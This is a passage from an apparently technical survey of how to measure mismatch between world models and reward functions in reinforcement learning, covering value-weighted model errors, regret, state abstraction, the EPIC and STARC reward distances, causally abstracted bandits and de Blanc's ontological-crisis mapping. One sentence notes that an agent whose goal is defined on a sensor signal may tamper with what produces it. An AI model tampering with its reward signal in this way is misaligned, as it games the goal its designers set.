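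At γ = 0.9, the bound on value error is 10 times the tolerance on single updates, but only about 1.5 times the same tolerance on ten updates in a row. The ten-update test is harder to pass because errors accumulate over the ten steps. Grimm and colleagues also prove that if the model's value for every policy is within δ of the true value, the policy that looks best in the model is worth at most 2δ less than the best policy, because the model's value can be up to δ too high for the first and up to δ too low for the second.

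### Does training on weighted errors help?

The first experiments on value equivalence, in 2020, compared it with maximum likelihood for agents that could not represent the world in full. Grimm and colleagues used Catch, in which a paddle intercepts falling balls, the Four Rooms grid, and a cart that balances a pole. In Catch and Four Rooms, they limited each model to k groups. The model gave each state a probability of belonging to each group, and predicted the next state from the group alone. Such a model resembles a coarse model, except that a state can belong partly to several groups.

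An agent that moved at random collected the data, and each setting had 30 runs. When the functions in the loss were the true values of randomly generated policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than maximum likelihood in every setting, with the largest advantage for the most restricted models. This comparison favored value-equivalent training, since a learner does not have the true values. But value-equivalent training also did better when the functions came from the set the agent could represent, including randomly generated neural networks for the cart.

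In their 2022 paper, Grimm and colleagues again used Four Rooms, this time fitting models to between 1 and 19 functions with random values between −10 and 10 and averaging the results over ten runs. Some of the most restricted models planned better when fitted to few functions than to many. Each extra function covers more of the values that planning might need, but a small model then fits every function less well.

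#### A loss that prefers the wrong model

The value-weighted error involves two averages, but a learner usually has only samples. One shortcut is to draw one next state from the model and one from the data, then square the difference between their values. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses of this kind can select the wrong model when the model is probabilistic. On average, the squared difference includes the variance of the model's predictions, so a model that is less variable than the world can have a lower loss than an accurate one.

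The three-state example shows how bad this can be. Suppose the model gives the third state probability q, where the true probability is 0.1. The expected loss is the squared error in the mean plus the variance of value in the model and in the world:

(10q − 1)² + 100q(1 − q) + 9 = 10 + 80q

The loss is 18 at the true probability but reaches its minimum of 10 at q = 0, so training leads to a model in which the only valuable state never occurs. More data does not fix this. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance of its predictions and subtracting that variance from the loss. In the example, the corrected loss is (10q − 1)² + 9, which is lowest at the true probability, q = 0.1.

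A deterministic model has no variance and so avoids the problem. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can give correct one-step values even in a random environment, if the states form a connected space and values change continuously across it. Some state then always has a value equal to the required average. The three-state example does not meet this condition, because none of its states has a value of 1.

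MuZero's loss has a further fault when the model is probabilistic, because it trains the value function as well as the model. Suppose a state leads with equal chance to states worth 0 and 10. If the loss compares independent draws from the model and the world, it is lowest when both successors have an estimated value of 5, even if the model is perfect. Subtracting the variance corrects the average but does not guarantee that each state's estimated value is correct. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss.

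In tests on 1,000 randomly generated small problems, the corrected loss gave the lowest error in predicted value except where the world was nearly deterministic. On seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. An uncorrected loss can therefore do poorly because of the sampling, so its poor results do not show that weighting by value is a bad idea.

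### Same total error, different plans

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, kept the total prediction error nearly constant and varied how it was distributed. Their agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six of them matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe colours and moving objects that have no effect on it.

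Most of Wang and colleagues' models apply the true rules and then add noise to chosen components of the state. They also trained neural networks on recorded moves. They measured total error as the average squared error over ten predicted steps. Their weighted version multiplies each component's error by how much the best achievable value changes, on average, when that component changes. The table shows selected results.

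| Model | Total error | Weighted error | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant components | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant components | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| Learned, all components weighted equally | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Learned, extra weight on key and door events | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Learned, irrelevant components left out of training | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

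The two noisy models differ by 1% in total error and by 60 percentage points in success rate. Across the 48 models with artificial noise, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for weighted error. The design partly explains this difference. The planner used only the six relevant components and scored them with the exact optimal values, so errors elsewhere could not have affected it. The experiment does measure how misleading total error can be.

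The evidence from learned models is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained seven models, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The network trained only on relevant components had the lowest weighted error but almost always failed, because its predictions drifted away from anything in its training data. An average over recorded moves can also hide a single decisive mistake. One network, trained on 12,000 random moves, had small average errors on every component, but its training data rarely included the agent picking up the key. The network never learned that event, so the door never opened in its predictions and the agent never reached the goal.

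Wang and colleagues also changed the task but kept the same world. In the new task, a colour that had been irrelevant determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on that colour fell from 97% success to 82%. A model with noise on a different, still irrelevant colour stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly higher.

### An error that no test reached

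A weighted error can only count mistakes that show up in the data. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studies world models written as computer programs, which a developer accepts if they reproduce a sample of observed transitions. In one example, a cart moves on a track with a small reward on the left and a larger one far to the right, but a wall blocks the way to the larger reward. The program leaves out the wall and is exact everywhere else, so it would pass a test with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ as long as no run in the sample hit the wall.

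With the wall at position 8, about 1.1% of random runs hit it, so a test of 40 runs misses it 63% of the time. A planner that used the true dynamics went left and earned 17.77 on average. With the accepted program, the same planner drove right, got stuck against the wall in every episode and earned 0.02. With the wall at position 10, the test misses it 91% of the time, and the planner earned 0.94 with the accepted program. When the wall was close to the start, the planner earned as little as 0.000013, but 40 random runs would almost certainly have exposed the error.

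Weighting by value would not have detected this error. In a sample without a collision, the measured error is 0 for every possible V. The bound on long-run value still holds, because it uses the largest error in any state, and the error at the wall is large. But the training loss averages over the data, which here include no collisions. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner selects actions with high predicted rewards, and so tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates. Yu and colleagues call this model exploitation and note that better average accuracy does not prevent it.

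Errors this narrow require abrupt changes. Aguilar Martín proves that if neither the world nor the model changes by more than L per unit of distance, an error of size η at one point means the error exceeds a tolerance τ everywhere within a distance of (η − τ)/2L. This result does not apply to the wall, because the wall stops the cart instantly. When language models wrote the programs for the cart and for a similar pendulum task, every sample without a collision led to an accepted program that omitted the obstacle. When the sample included collisions, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts.

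### Where the weights come from

The main weakness of value-weighted error is that it needs V. An agent usually learns a model to work out values, so, as *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes, it does not know the right weights when it starts. Wrong weights can hide any mistake. If the agent believes that the third state is worth 0, like the other two, then every model of the three states has a value-weighted error of 0. The same happens with a utility that gives safe and toxic water equal value.

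Farahmand first dealt with the unknown value function V by taking the worst case over a class of functions. This protects against a wrong guess only if the class includes the true value function, and a broader class reduces the benefit of weighting. In 2018, he instead used the agent's current estimate of V and refit the model each time the estimate changed.

The second method can work, even though it looks circular. Suppose the agent starts with a value of 0 everywhere and knows the rewards. The first update adds the immediate rewards, so the next model must correctly predict moves into rewarding states, and the model after that must correctly predict moves towards those states. If each model has no weighted error for the current estimate, every update matches the one the real world would give, and the estimates converge to the true values. In practice the errors are not 0, and they carry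 over from one round to the next. Earlier studies found the method unstable, but Voelcker and colleagues found it stable with a modern network design. Once they added a loss for predicting the next state's features, it also matched or beat MuZero-style training on their control tasks.

Swapping the roles of world and model in the second line of the bound's derivation replaces the weights v_π with v̂_π, which the agent can compute from its own model. The rest of the argument is unchanged. The agent still needs real data from every state where a difference between the world and the model could matter, to find out what that difference is.

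Grimm and colleagues calculate how much a wrong value function can cost. Suppose the estimated value of every policy is within α of its true value, and the model passes the k-step test on those estimates with tolerance ε. The policy that is best in the model then loses at most

2(ε + 2γᵏα) / (1 − γᵏ)

At γ = 0.9, each unit of α adds as much as 36 to this limit for single updates, but only about 2.1 for ten updates in a row, because longer updates rely more on rewards and less on the estimate of what comes afterwards. The formula is reassuring only if one can put a limit on α, which again requires some knowledge of the true values.

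Precise weights may not be necessary. In a subset of 24 of their noisy models, Wang and colleagues found that marking each component as relevant or irrelevant predicted success as well as the exact weights did. But when they estimated the weights from data, about 40% of the weight went to irrelevant components, and the resulting measure was no better than total error. Wrongly marking a single irrelevant colour as relevant weakened the correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out half of the relevant components did no harm, but only because the artificial noise affected all six equally. A learned model could be accurate on the included components and wrong on an omitted one.

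## Measuring mismatch by regret and by best actions

A large error in value may not change any decision, while a tiny error can change one if two options are close in value. Anyone who cares only about decisions might therefore measure what an agent loses by acting on the wrong model and ignore errors in value.

### Regret between two models

Let A and B be two models of the same decision, each with its own rewards, so that each gives every policy π a value, v_A(π) or v_B(π). If π_B is a best policy in B, the regret of acting on B when A sets the standard is

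reg(A, B) = max_π v_A(π) − v_A(π_B)

Suppose there is a single choice between left and right, and three models assign the following values to the two actions. The last three columns give the regret of acting on each model.

| Model | Left | Right | Regret by the first model's standard | By the second's | By the third's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
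| Third | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |

Regret is not symmetric, so it is not a distance. Acting on the third model gives a regret of 10 under the first model, but acting on the first gives a regret of only 0.1 under the third.

It would also satisfy the triangle inequality, so going from one point to another through a third would never be shorter than going directly. Regret violates this badly, since it is 0 from the first model to the second and 0.1 from the second to the third, but 10 from the first to the third.

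Making regret symmetrical does not help. Adding the two directions gives 0, 0.2 and 10.1 for the three figures, and taking the larger gives 0, 0.1 and 10. Taking the smaller gives 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which is consistent, but the consistency fails if we add a fourth model that values left at 0 and right at 10. The smaller regret is then 0 between the first and second models, 0.1 between the second and fourth, and 10 between the first and fourth.

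The problem arises because the second model gives the actions almost equal values. Every mistake has a small regret when measured by that model, so it is close to models that disagree completely with each other. Dividing each regret by the range of values in the model used to compute it removes the problem in this example, but not in general. Consider three models of a choice among three actions, with values (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.99, 0) and (0, 1, 0). All have a range of 1, yet the regrets are 0 from the first to the second, 0.01 from the second to the third, and 1 from the first to the third.

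Regret does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so one cannot use it to check a model in stages. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) considers a case where the true reward is expensive to consult, so a developer obtains one good approximation and compares all later candidates with that. If the comparison uses a distance, a candidate close to the approximation is also close to the true reward. But a candidate with low regret under the approximation may have enormous regret under the true reward.

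### Ties and near-ties

If a model values left and right equally, it does not determine which to choose, so the regret of acting on it, measured by the first model, is 0 or 10 depending on the action taken. One can use the regret of the worst tied action, the regret of the best, or an average. Using the worst is cautious and still gives every model a regret of 0 by its own standard. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) avoids having to pick one of these by comparing the whole set of best actions in each state. It ignores how often a policy takes each of the tied actions, since those frequencies carry no information about the reward.

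No convention removes the jump in regret at a tie. If the second model's value for right rises from 0 to just over 0.1, the regret of acting on that model, measured by the first model, goes from 0 to 10. Regret is never more than twice the largest error in value, so the second model must already have had a large error that caused no regret until the tie broke. The largest difference in value is a proper distance, but it counts differences that don't affect the choice. For example, it is 9.9 between the first and second models, which always lead to the same choice.

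Ties are also hard to detect when an agent has to estimate values from experience. In an example from *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005), two actions are both worth 3, but one learning run estimated them at 3.00 and 2.60. Taken at face value, these estimates would make only one action look best, and the agent would keep a distinction it could safely drop. Jong and Stone therefore ran the learner 25 times and tested whether the difference was consistent.

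### The ladder of state abstractions

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out the five-step ranking of coarsenings that runs from preserving the one-step model to preserving only the best action. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a world model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) The top rung, also called bisimulation, merges s and t only if, for every action a and every coarse state s̄′,

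r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ_{s′ in s̄′} p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_{s′ in s̄′} p(s′ | t, a)

The table also gives two results that Walsh and colleagues report for each rung, one for an agent that plans in the coarse model and one for Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent adjusts its estimate of an action's value after every step, using the reward it received and its estimate for the next coarse state.

| What merged states share | What the coarse model can forget | Result of planning | Result of Q-learning |
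|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each coarse state | Details that never affect reward | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action, under every policy that treats merged states alike | Where an action leads, if the totals agree | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action when the best policy follows | What happens after later mistakes | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | How good the other actions are | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the highest-rated actions are optimal |
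| The best action | How good the state is | Can fail | Can fail |

Suppose three actions are worth 5, 3 and 1 in state s. The third rung allows us to merge s with another state only if the actions are worth 5, 3 and 1 there too. The fourth rung also allows the merge if they are worth 5, 1 and 3 in the other state, and the fifth allows it even if they are worth 9, 1 and 3.

Planning works down to the fourth rung because that rung preserves the value of each coarse state, which the fifth loses. Planning needs these values because it passes them backwards, so that the value of an action includes the value of the state it leads to. Only the best action in a state contributes to that state's value.

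A simplified version of Jong and Stone's example shows the result. It begins with a choice between actions a and b. Action a earns 0 and leads to a good state, where either action earns 3. Action b earns 1 and leads to a poor state, where a earns 0 and b earns 1. The episode ends after the second action. The best plan is to start with a, for a total of 3, since starting with b earns at most 2.

In both the good state and the poor state, b is a best action, so the fifth rung allows us to merge them. But in the merged model, a and b both lead from the start to the merged state, and b earns 1 more on the way, so the agent starts with b and loses 1. No choice of weights for the merged states prevents this, because the merged state's value adds the same amount to the value of both actions.

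To address this problem, Jong and Stone let the agent ignore the detail only while it carries out a particular routine. The agent learns when to use the routine the same way it learns when to use any other action, with the full state description available. In a simulated taxi, for instance, the passenger's destination is irrelevant until the passenger is on board, so a routine for reaching the passenger can ignore it.

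### Why agreement on best actions is fragile

In that example, an agent that just followed the correct instruction for each coarse state would do well, but only as long as nothing else changed.

The available options may change. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and no test in that environment reveals a problem. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. The fourth rung has the same weakness. If three actions have values 5, 3 and 1 in one state and 5, 1 and 3 in another, merging the states loses the information needed to choose the best remaining action when the first is unavailable.

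The rewards may change too. Only the top rung gives a general guarantee that the grouping will still work, and only for new rewards that depend on nothing but the action and the coarse state. Merged states still have the same chances of reaching each coarse state, so they remain equivalent under such a reward. In the water example, the division into clear and cloudy is on the top rung for any reward that depends only on clarity, but the guarantee doesn't cover a reward for safety. On the lower rungs, even a new reward for clarity could require a different grouping, because the states were merged using values computed from the old reward.

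Policies that are equally good in one problem may not be equally good in another. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes a grouping in which the same sequence of actions has the same expected outcome from every merged state. Even so, the coarse model of the old problem in one example has two optimal policies, and only one of them is optimal in the new problem. An agent that learned the other one transfers an inferior policy, although it made no mistake in the old problem.

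Finally, details that are irrelevant one at a time may matter together. Jong and Stone point out that if a description contains two copies of an essential variable, each copy is irrelevant given the other. Removing every variable that tests as irrelevant on its own would therefore remove both.

### From regret to a distance between rewards

Regret can fail as a measure of mismatch because it depends on the scale of the values and is based only on the best policy. Gleave and colleagues, and later *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), constructed proper distances that are related to regret. These distances compare the reward functions of two parties that use the same states and actions.

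Strictly, these are pseudometrics. A pseudometric is symmetrical and obeys the triangle inequality, but it can be 0 between two different things. That is useful here because different reward functions can rank all policies in the same way. One such difference is scale: doubling every reward changes no ranking. Another is potential shaping, which adds a bonus of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each move from s to s′, where Φ gives every state a number. Along any sequence of states, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

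#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues call their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version from which potential shaping has disappeared:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises Φ(s′), for example, the first term goes up and the second goes down by the same amount. The measure then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

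D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by scale and shaping. It is 1 for perfectly opposed rewards.

Gleave and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimal for one reward function but judged by another, its regret is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ). D is the distance between the two reward functions, ‖R‖ is the size of the one used to judge the policy, and K measures how poorly the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies use. With uniform coverage, K can be as high as the number of possible transitions, which is 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 for the water supply. At γ = 0.5, the factor in front of ‖R‖D is then 1,024. The bound shows that regret goes to 0 as the distance does, but at moderate distances it allows almost any loss.

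Because EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, the guarantee extends to untested environments, as long as the coverage is adequate. However, no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues note that if every action leads to a random state, all policies are equally good, so regret is 0 however much the rewards differ.

#### STARC

Skalse and colleagues obtain guarantees in both directions by fixing the transition probabilities. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures with three steps. The first removes potential shaping and also any difference that leaves the expected reward of each action unchanged. One way is to choose any policy π and compute

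c(R)(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · ( R(s, a, s′) + γv_π(s′) ) − v_π(s)

This is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. The second step divides the result by a measure of its size, such as the gap between the best and worst policies. The third step computes an ordinary distance between the two results.

For the three models of left and right, let π choose at random. In the first model, the average value of left and right is 5, so the first step turns (10, 0) into (5, −5). Dividing by the range of 10 gives (0.5, −0.5). The second model also becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the third becomes (−0.5, 0.5). If we measure distance by the largest difference, the first two models are at distance 0 from each other, and each is at distance 1 from the third.

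The case with three actions is more revealing, because there dividing by the range was not enough:

| Pair of models | Regret by the standard of the first in the pair | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.99, 0) | 0 | 0.66 |
| (1, 0.99, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The two models in the first pair have the same best action, but the second action is worthless in one model and nearly the best in the other. STARC reflects this difference, while regret between best policies does not.

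STARC has a guarantee that covers every pair of policies. Write v₁ and v₂ for the values of policies under rewards R₁ and R₂, and range₁ for the gap between the best and worst values under R₁. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever v₂(π₂) ≥ v₂(π₁),

v₁(π₁) − v₁(π₂) ≤ U · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂)

An agent might thus give up any policy for another that is at least as good under R₂. If d is small, the agent loses little under R₁, as a share of what is at stake. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some exchange of this kind loses at least L · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂). (Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.)

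Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is sound and complete. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics agree up to constant factors, so STARC leaves little room for improvement by this standard.

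Together, the two guarantees keep the worst loss over all exchanges, as a share of the range, between L and U times a proper distance. This loss can therefore break the triangle inequality by a factor of at most U/L. The flaw in regret between best policies is that it can break the inequality by any factor.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense. Its bound grows with the size of the reward function, which can be huge even if all policies have nearly the same value. EPIC can also assign a positive distance between two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment.

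The theorems do not give the sizes of U and L, so experiments help show how well the measures perform in practice. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC measure that measures size and distance the same way. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflated it. The estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The opposite reward came out at 1.71 and two others fell in between, so the ranking was still right.

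#### What the two parties must share

A STARC distance between two reward functions holds for only one set of transition probabilities. Suppose a filter produces clear water with probability 0.8 and an additive does so with probability 0.9. One reward function gives 1 for clear water and 0 for cloudy water. Another gives 0.8 for using the filter and 0.9 for using the additive, whatever the result. Both functions give each action the same expected reward, so the distance between them is 0. If the additive's probability of producing clear water fell to 0.5, the filter would be the better choice under the first function, but the additive would still be better under the second.

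Similarly, a huge penalty for toxic water from the filter has no effect on the distance, because the filter never produces toxic water. EPIC does count such a penalty if the chosen transitions include impossible ones. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, because they may become possible after deployment.

Both measures require utilities defined over the same states, which is a more serious limitation when a person and a machine have different world models. If one utility is defined over clear and cloudy and the other over the four fine states, someone must translate one of them before the utilities can be compared with either measure. The measures can detect a disagreement about what is good only after the parties agree on a set of states.

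### The same reward in different world models

In the opposite case, the reward is shared and the world models differ. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) train a world model before anyone has specified a task, and ask how much regret it could later cause. Regret is asymmetric, but that does no harm here because the model is measured against the real environment.

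Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π̂ the best in the model. The regret of π̂ is at most the model's error in the value of π* plus its error in the value of π̂, and each error is small if the model predicts well wherever that policy goes. With rewards between 0 and 1, Rigter and colleagues obtain

regret ≤ 2γ / (1 − γ)² · ( TV* + TV^ )

TV* and TV^ are the average total variation distances between the model's predictions and the truth in the situations that π* and π̂ encounter in the model. At γ = 0.9, the factor is 180 and no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound rules nothing out unless the two averages add up to less than about 0.056.

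Both policies are unknown because the future reward is unknown. Rigter and colleagues replace them with an exploration policy that seeks out the model's largest errors, which yields a bound for every reward function at once. However, the bound depends on total variation, which does not take value into account.

For their bound, Rigter and colleagues also assume that the model's internal states are detailed enough that, with the right transition probabilities, every policy would have its correct value under every reward. Any remaining error then comes from the transition probabilities. A model that represented safe and toxic water as the same state would violate this assumption if the reward depended on whether the water was safe, and the bound would no longer apply.

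### When a coarse model keeps the best action

Research on causally abstracted bandits addresses this gap directly, because the two models it compares have different variables. A bandit is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) connect a fine bandit to a coarse one by mapping fine actions to coarse actions and fine rewards to coarse rewards. They then ask whether the best fine action corresponds to the best coarse action.

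Zennaro and colleagues prove that a coarse model can give the correct probabilities for the coarse rewards of every action and still not preserve the best action. In a contrived counterexample, one action succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Swapping the names of the two actions, and also the labels "success" and "failure", leaves all the probabilities correct but maps the best action to the worst.

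Requiring that better rewards stay better rules this out, but the coarse model can still get the best action wrong. Suppose action a always earns 1, while b earns 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.8. The coarse model keeps the order of the rewards and all the probabilities but counts the reward of 2 as 10, so b averages 4 and looks better than a.

Zennaro and colleagues therefore measure two errors. One is the causal-abstraction error e, applied here to rewards instead of states. The other is the reward discrepancy s, which is the largest change that the translation itself makes to the distribution of rewards. Both are Wasserstein distances of a kind that squares the distance moved before averaging. An action's average reward in the coarse model differs from its average in the fine one by at most e + s. It follows that the coarse model keeps the best action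 if

e + s ≤ ½ × (the smallest gap between the best action and a worse one)

The condition uses half the gap because translation may lower the best action's value by e + s and raise its closest rival's by the same amount. In the example with a and b, the gap is 0.2, so the condition allows a total error of 0.1. The causal-abstraction error is 0, but the reward discrepancy is about 5.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the coarse model had doubled every reward, the discrepancy would also have exceeded 0.1, but a would still have been the best action.

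Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, require less of the coarse model. They prove that the coarse counterpart of the best fine action is within 2(e + s) of the best coarse action. An agent can therefore use a coarse model, which takes less compute, to discard every option that falls further behind, and examine the rest in the fine model. They tested this on choosing which community to lock down in a simulated epidemic, with a coarse model that combined communities into larger ones. An agent that first ran 20 trials in the coarse model had lower regret over 100 trials in the fine model than an agent that used only the fine model, provided that the cut-off was small enough. They acknowledge that the correct cut-off may be unknown, since it depends on both errors.

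In the water example, the clarity forecasts are exact, so e = 0 and only s matters. Suppose that toxic water is worth 10 less than equally clear safe water, so that clear toxic water is worth −9 and cloudy toxic water −10. The filter is then worth 0.8 and the additive −9.1, a gap of 9.9. Translating the rewards back into 1 for clear and 0 for cloudy raises the reward for every outcome of the additive by 10, so s = 10, above the 4.95 that the condition allows. The cut-off would be 20, and the agent would keep both treatments for closer examination. However, this result requires someone to supply the values −9 and −10. If the fine rewards are just the householder's 1 for clear and 0 for cloudy, s = 0 and the condition certifies the additive as the best choice.

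## Carrying values from a coarse model into a finer one

The householder's utility covers only clear and cloudy water, so someone has to extend it to the four fine states before any of the measures can score the fine model. None of the measures tests whether the extension is right.

### The pulled-back utility

The simplest rule gives each fine state the utility of the coarse state that contains it:

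(U∘φ)(s) = U(φ(s))

This pulled-back utility assigns 1 to clear-safe and clear-toxic and 0 to the two cloudy states, so both treatments keep the values they had in the coarse model.

The rule needs a coarsening map, so it does not apply directly to cross-cutting models. It also assumes that nothing inside a coarse state affects its worth, which can be strange even when the missing detail is only a matter of degree. Suppose a gauge divides the contents of a tank, from 0 to 99 litres, into four bands of 25, and the owner values the bands at 0, 1, 2 and 3. In a finer model that counts litres, the pulled-back utility is a step function, so ten more litres are worth nothing to an owner with 5 litres but a full point to an owner with 20. The linear utility (litres − 12)/25 has the same average in every band as the owner's utility, but makes ten more litres worth 0.4 to both. Both utilities fit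 the owner's four values, so U∘φ is a default that needs further justification.

### Fitting a map between two models

An agent that replaces its world model with a better one may lack a mapping between the old states and the new ones. De Blanc proposed deriving this mapping from the models themselves. De Blanc rejects defining the agent's goal on its sensor readings, which would avoid the problem because the readings stay the same when the model changes. The reasons given are that designers care about the environment, and that an agent whose goal is defined on a signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

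His models have a finite number of states. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ holds the transition probabilities, and a matrix A holds the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

The translation uses two stochastic maps. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and φ⁻¹ does the same in the other direction, though it need not be a true inverse. The utility of a new state s is then an average over old states s̄:

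U₁(s) = Σ_s̄ φ(s̄ | s) · U(s̄)

This is the pulled-back utility again if φ sends each new state to a single old one.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, never on the names of the states, and to be an exact match when the models are copies of each other. He therefore asks how well each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model by way of the old one, translate the state with φ, apply the old transition, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The best pair of maps minimises

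Σ_a KL(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_a KL(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each KL term adds up the divergences for all starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why de Blanc chose the KL divergence, which is not symmetrical. The sum as a whole is symmetrical, since exchanging the two models together with the maps leaves it unchanged. The choice still matters because the infinite penalty for ruling out a possible outcome forces the maps to spread probability over all the possible outcomes.

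#### The corridor

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Crossing it takes four moves instead of three, so no map can match the two models exactly.

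De Blanc searched for good maps by hill-climbing from random starting points and found several local optima. The table shows φ from the best of ten runs and the utilities φ assigns to the five cells. The last two columns use the same map for goals de Blanc did not consider.

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Goal: right end (0, 0, 0, 1) | Goal: second cell (0, 1, 0, 0) | Further right is better (0, 1, 2, 3) |
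|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 | 1.495 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The right end keeps its utility of 1 and the other cells get 0, so the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc thinks this is the most plausible answer, and that stopping one step short would be a stretch. The result depends largely on the sensors. Only one cell in each model gives the "right end" reading, so matching it with any other cell would greatly increase the mismatch. The inner cells all give the same reading, and the mapping splits the middle one, which has no counterpart, almost evenly between two old cells.

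The fit is worse inside the corridor than at its ends. Moving left from the fourth new cell leads to the third. In the old model, the same move goes from the third cell to the second, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new second cell with probability 0.715 and the new third with only 0.270. At the ends, translating a state to the old model and back nearly recovers the original information, as De Blanc observes, but the new middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of coming back as either neighbour.

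#### What a good fit can blur

De Blanc's objective does not include the utility, so the map is the same whatever the agent wants. The split does no harm to the agent in the last column of the table, who prefers cells further to the right, because a value of about 1.5 is sensible for a cell between 1 and 2. The split can do harm if the agent cares about one inner cell in particular. Suppose the agent values the second cell at 1 because it has a charging socket, and the right end at 0.4 because it has a spare battery. In the real corridor of five cells, the socket is in the second cell, but something blocks the way to it. The translated utility gives the middle cell 0.503, so the agent waits there, where there is nothing, and forgoes the battery. Measured by what is really in the corridor, its regret is 0.4.

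A value-weighted objective would be a natural remedy, but the original utility U can directly weight only the half of the sum that compares distributions over old states. The other half compares distributions over new states, whose values depend on the map that the agent is trying to find.

The local optima are a further difficulty, because each is a different translation and may give the new states different utilities. Ten runs on a corridor of five cells reveal little about how serious this problem is in larger models, and de Blanc says the method needs too much computation for those models. He calls it ad hoc and hopes that others will find something better. Another participant in the online discussion thought it was too early to look for an algorithm, because many hard philosophical questions about the choice of model were still open.

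In the water supply example, the method gives the same result as the simple rule. If the only sensor reading in both models is whether the water looks clear, the best φ is the coarsening map, so the result is the pulled-back utility.

### Rescuing the utility function

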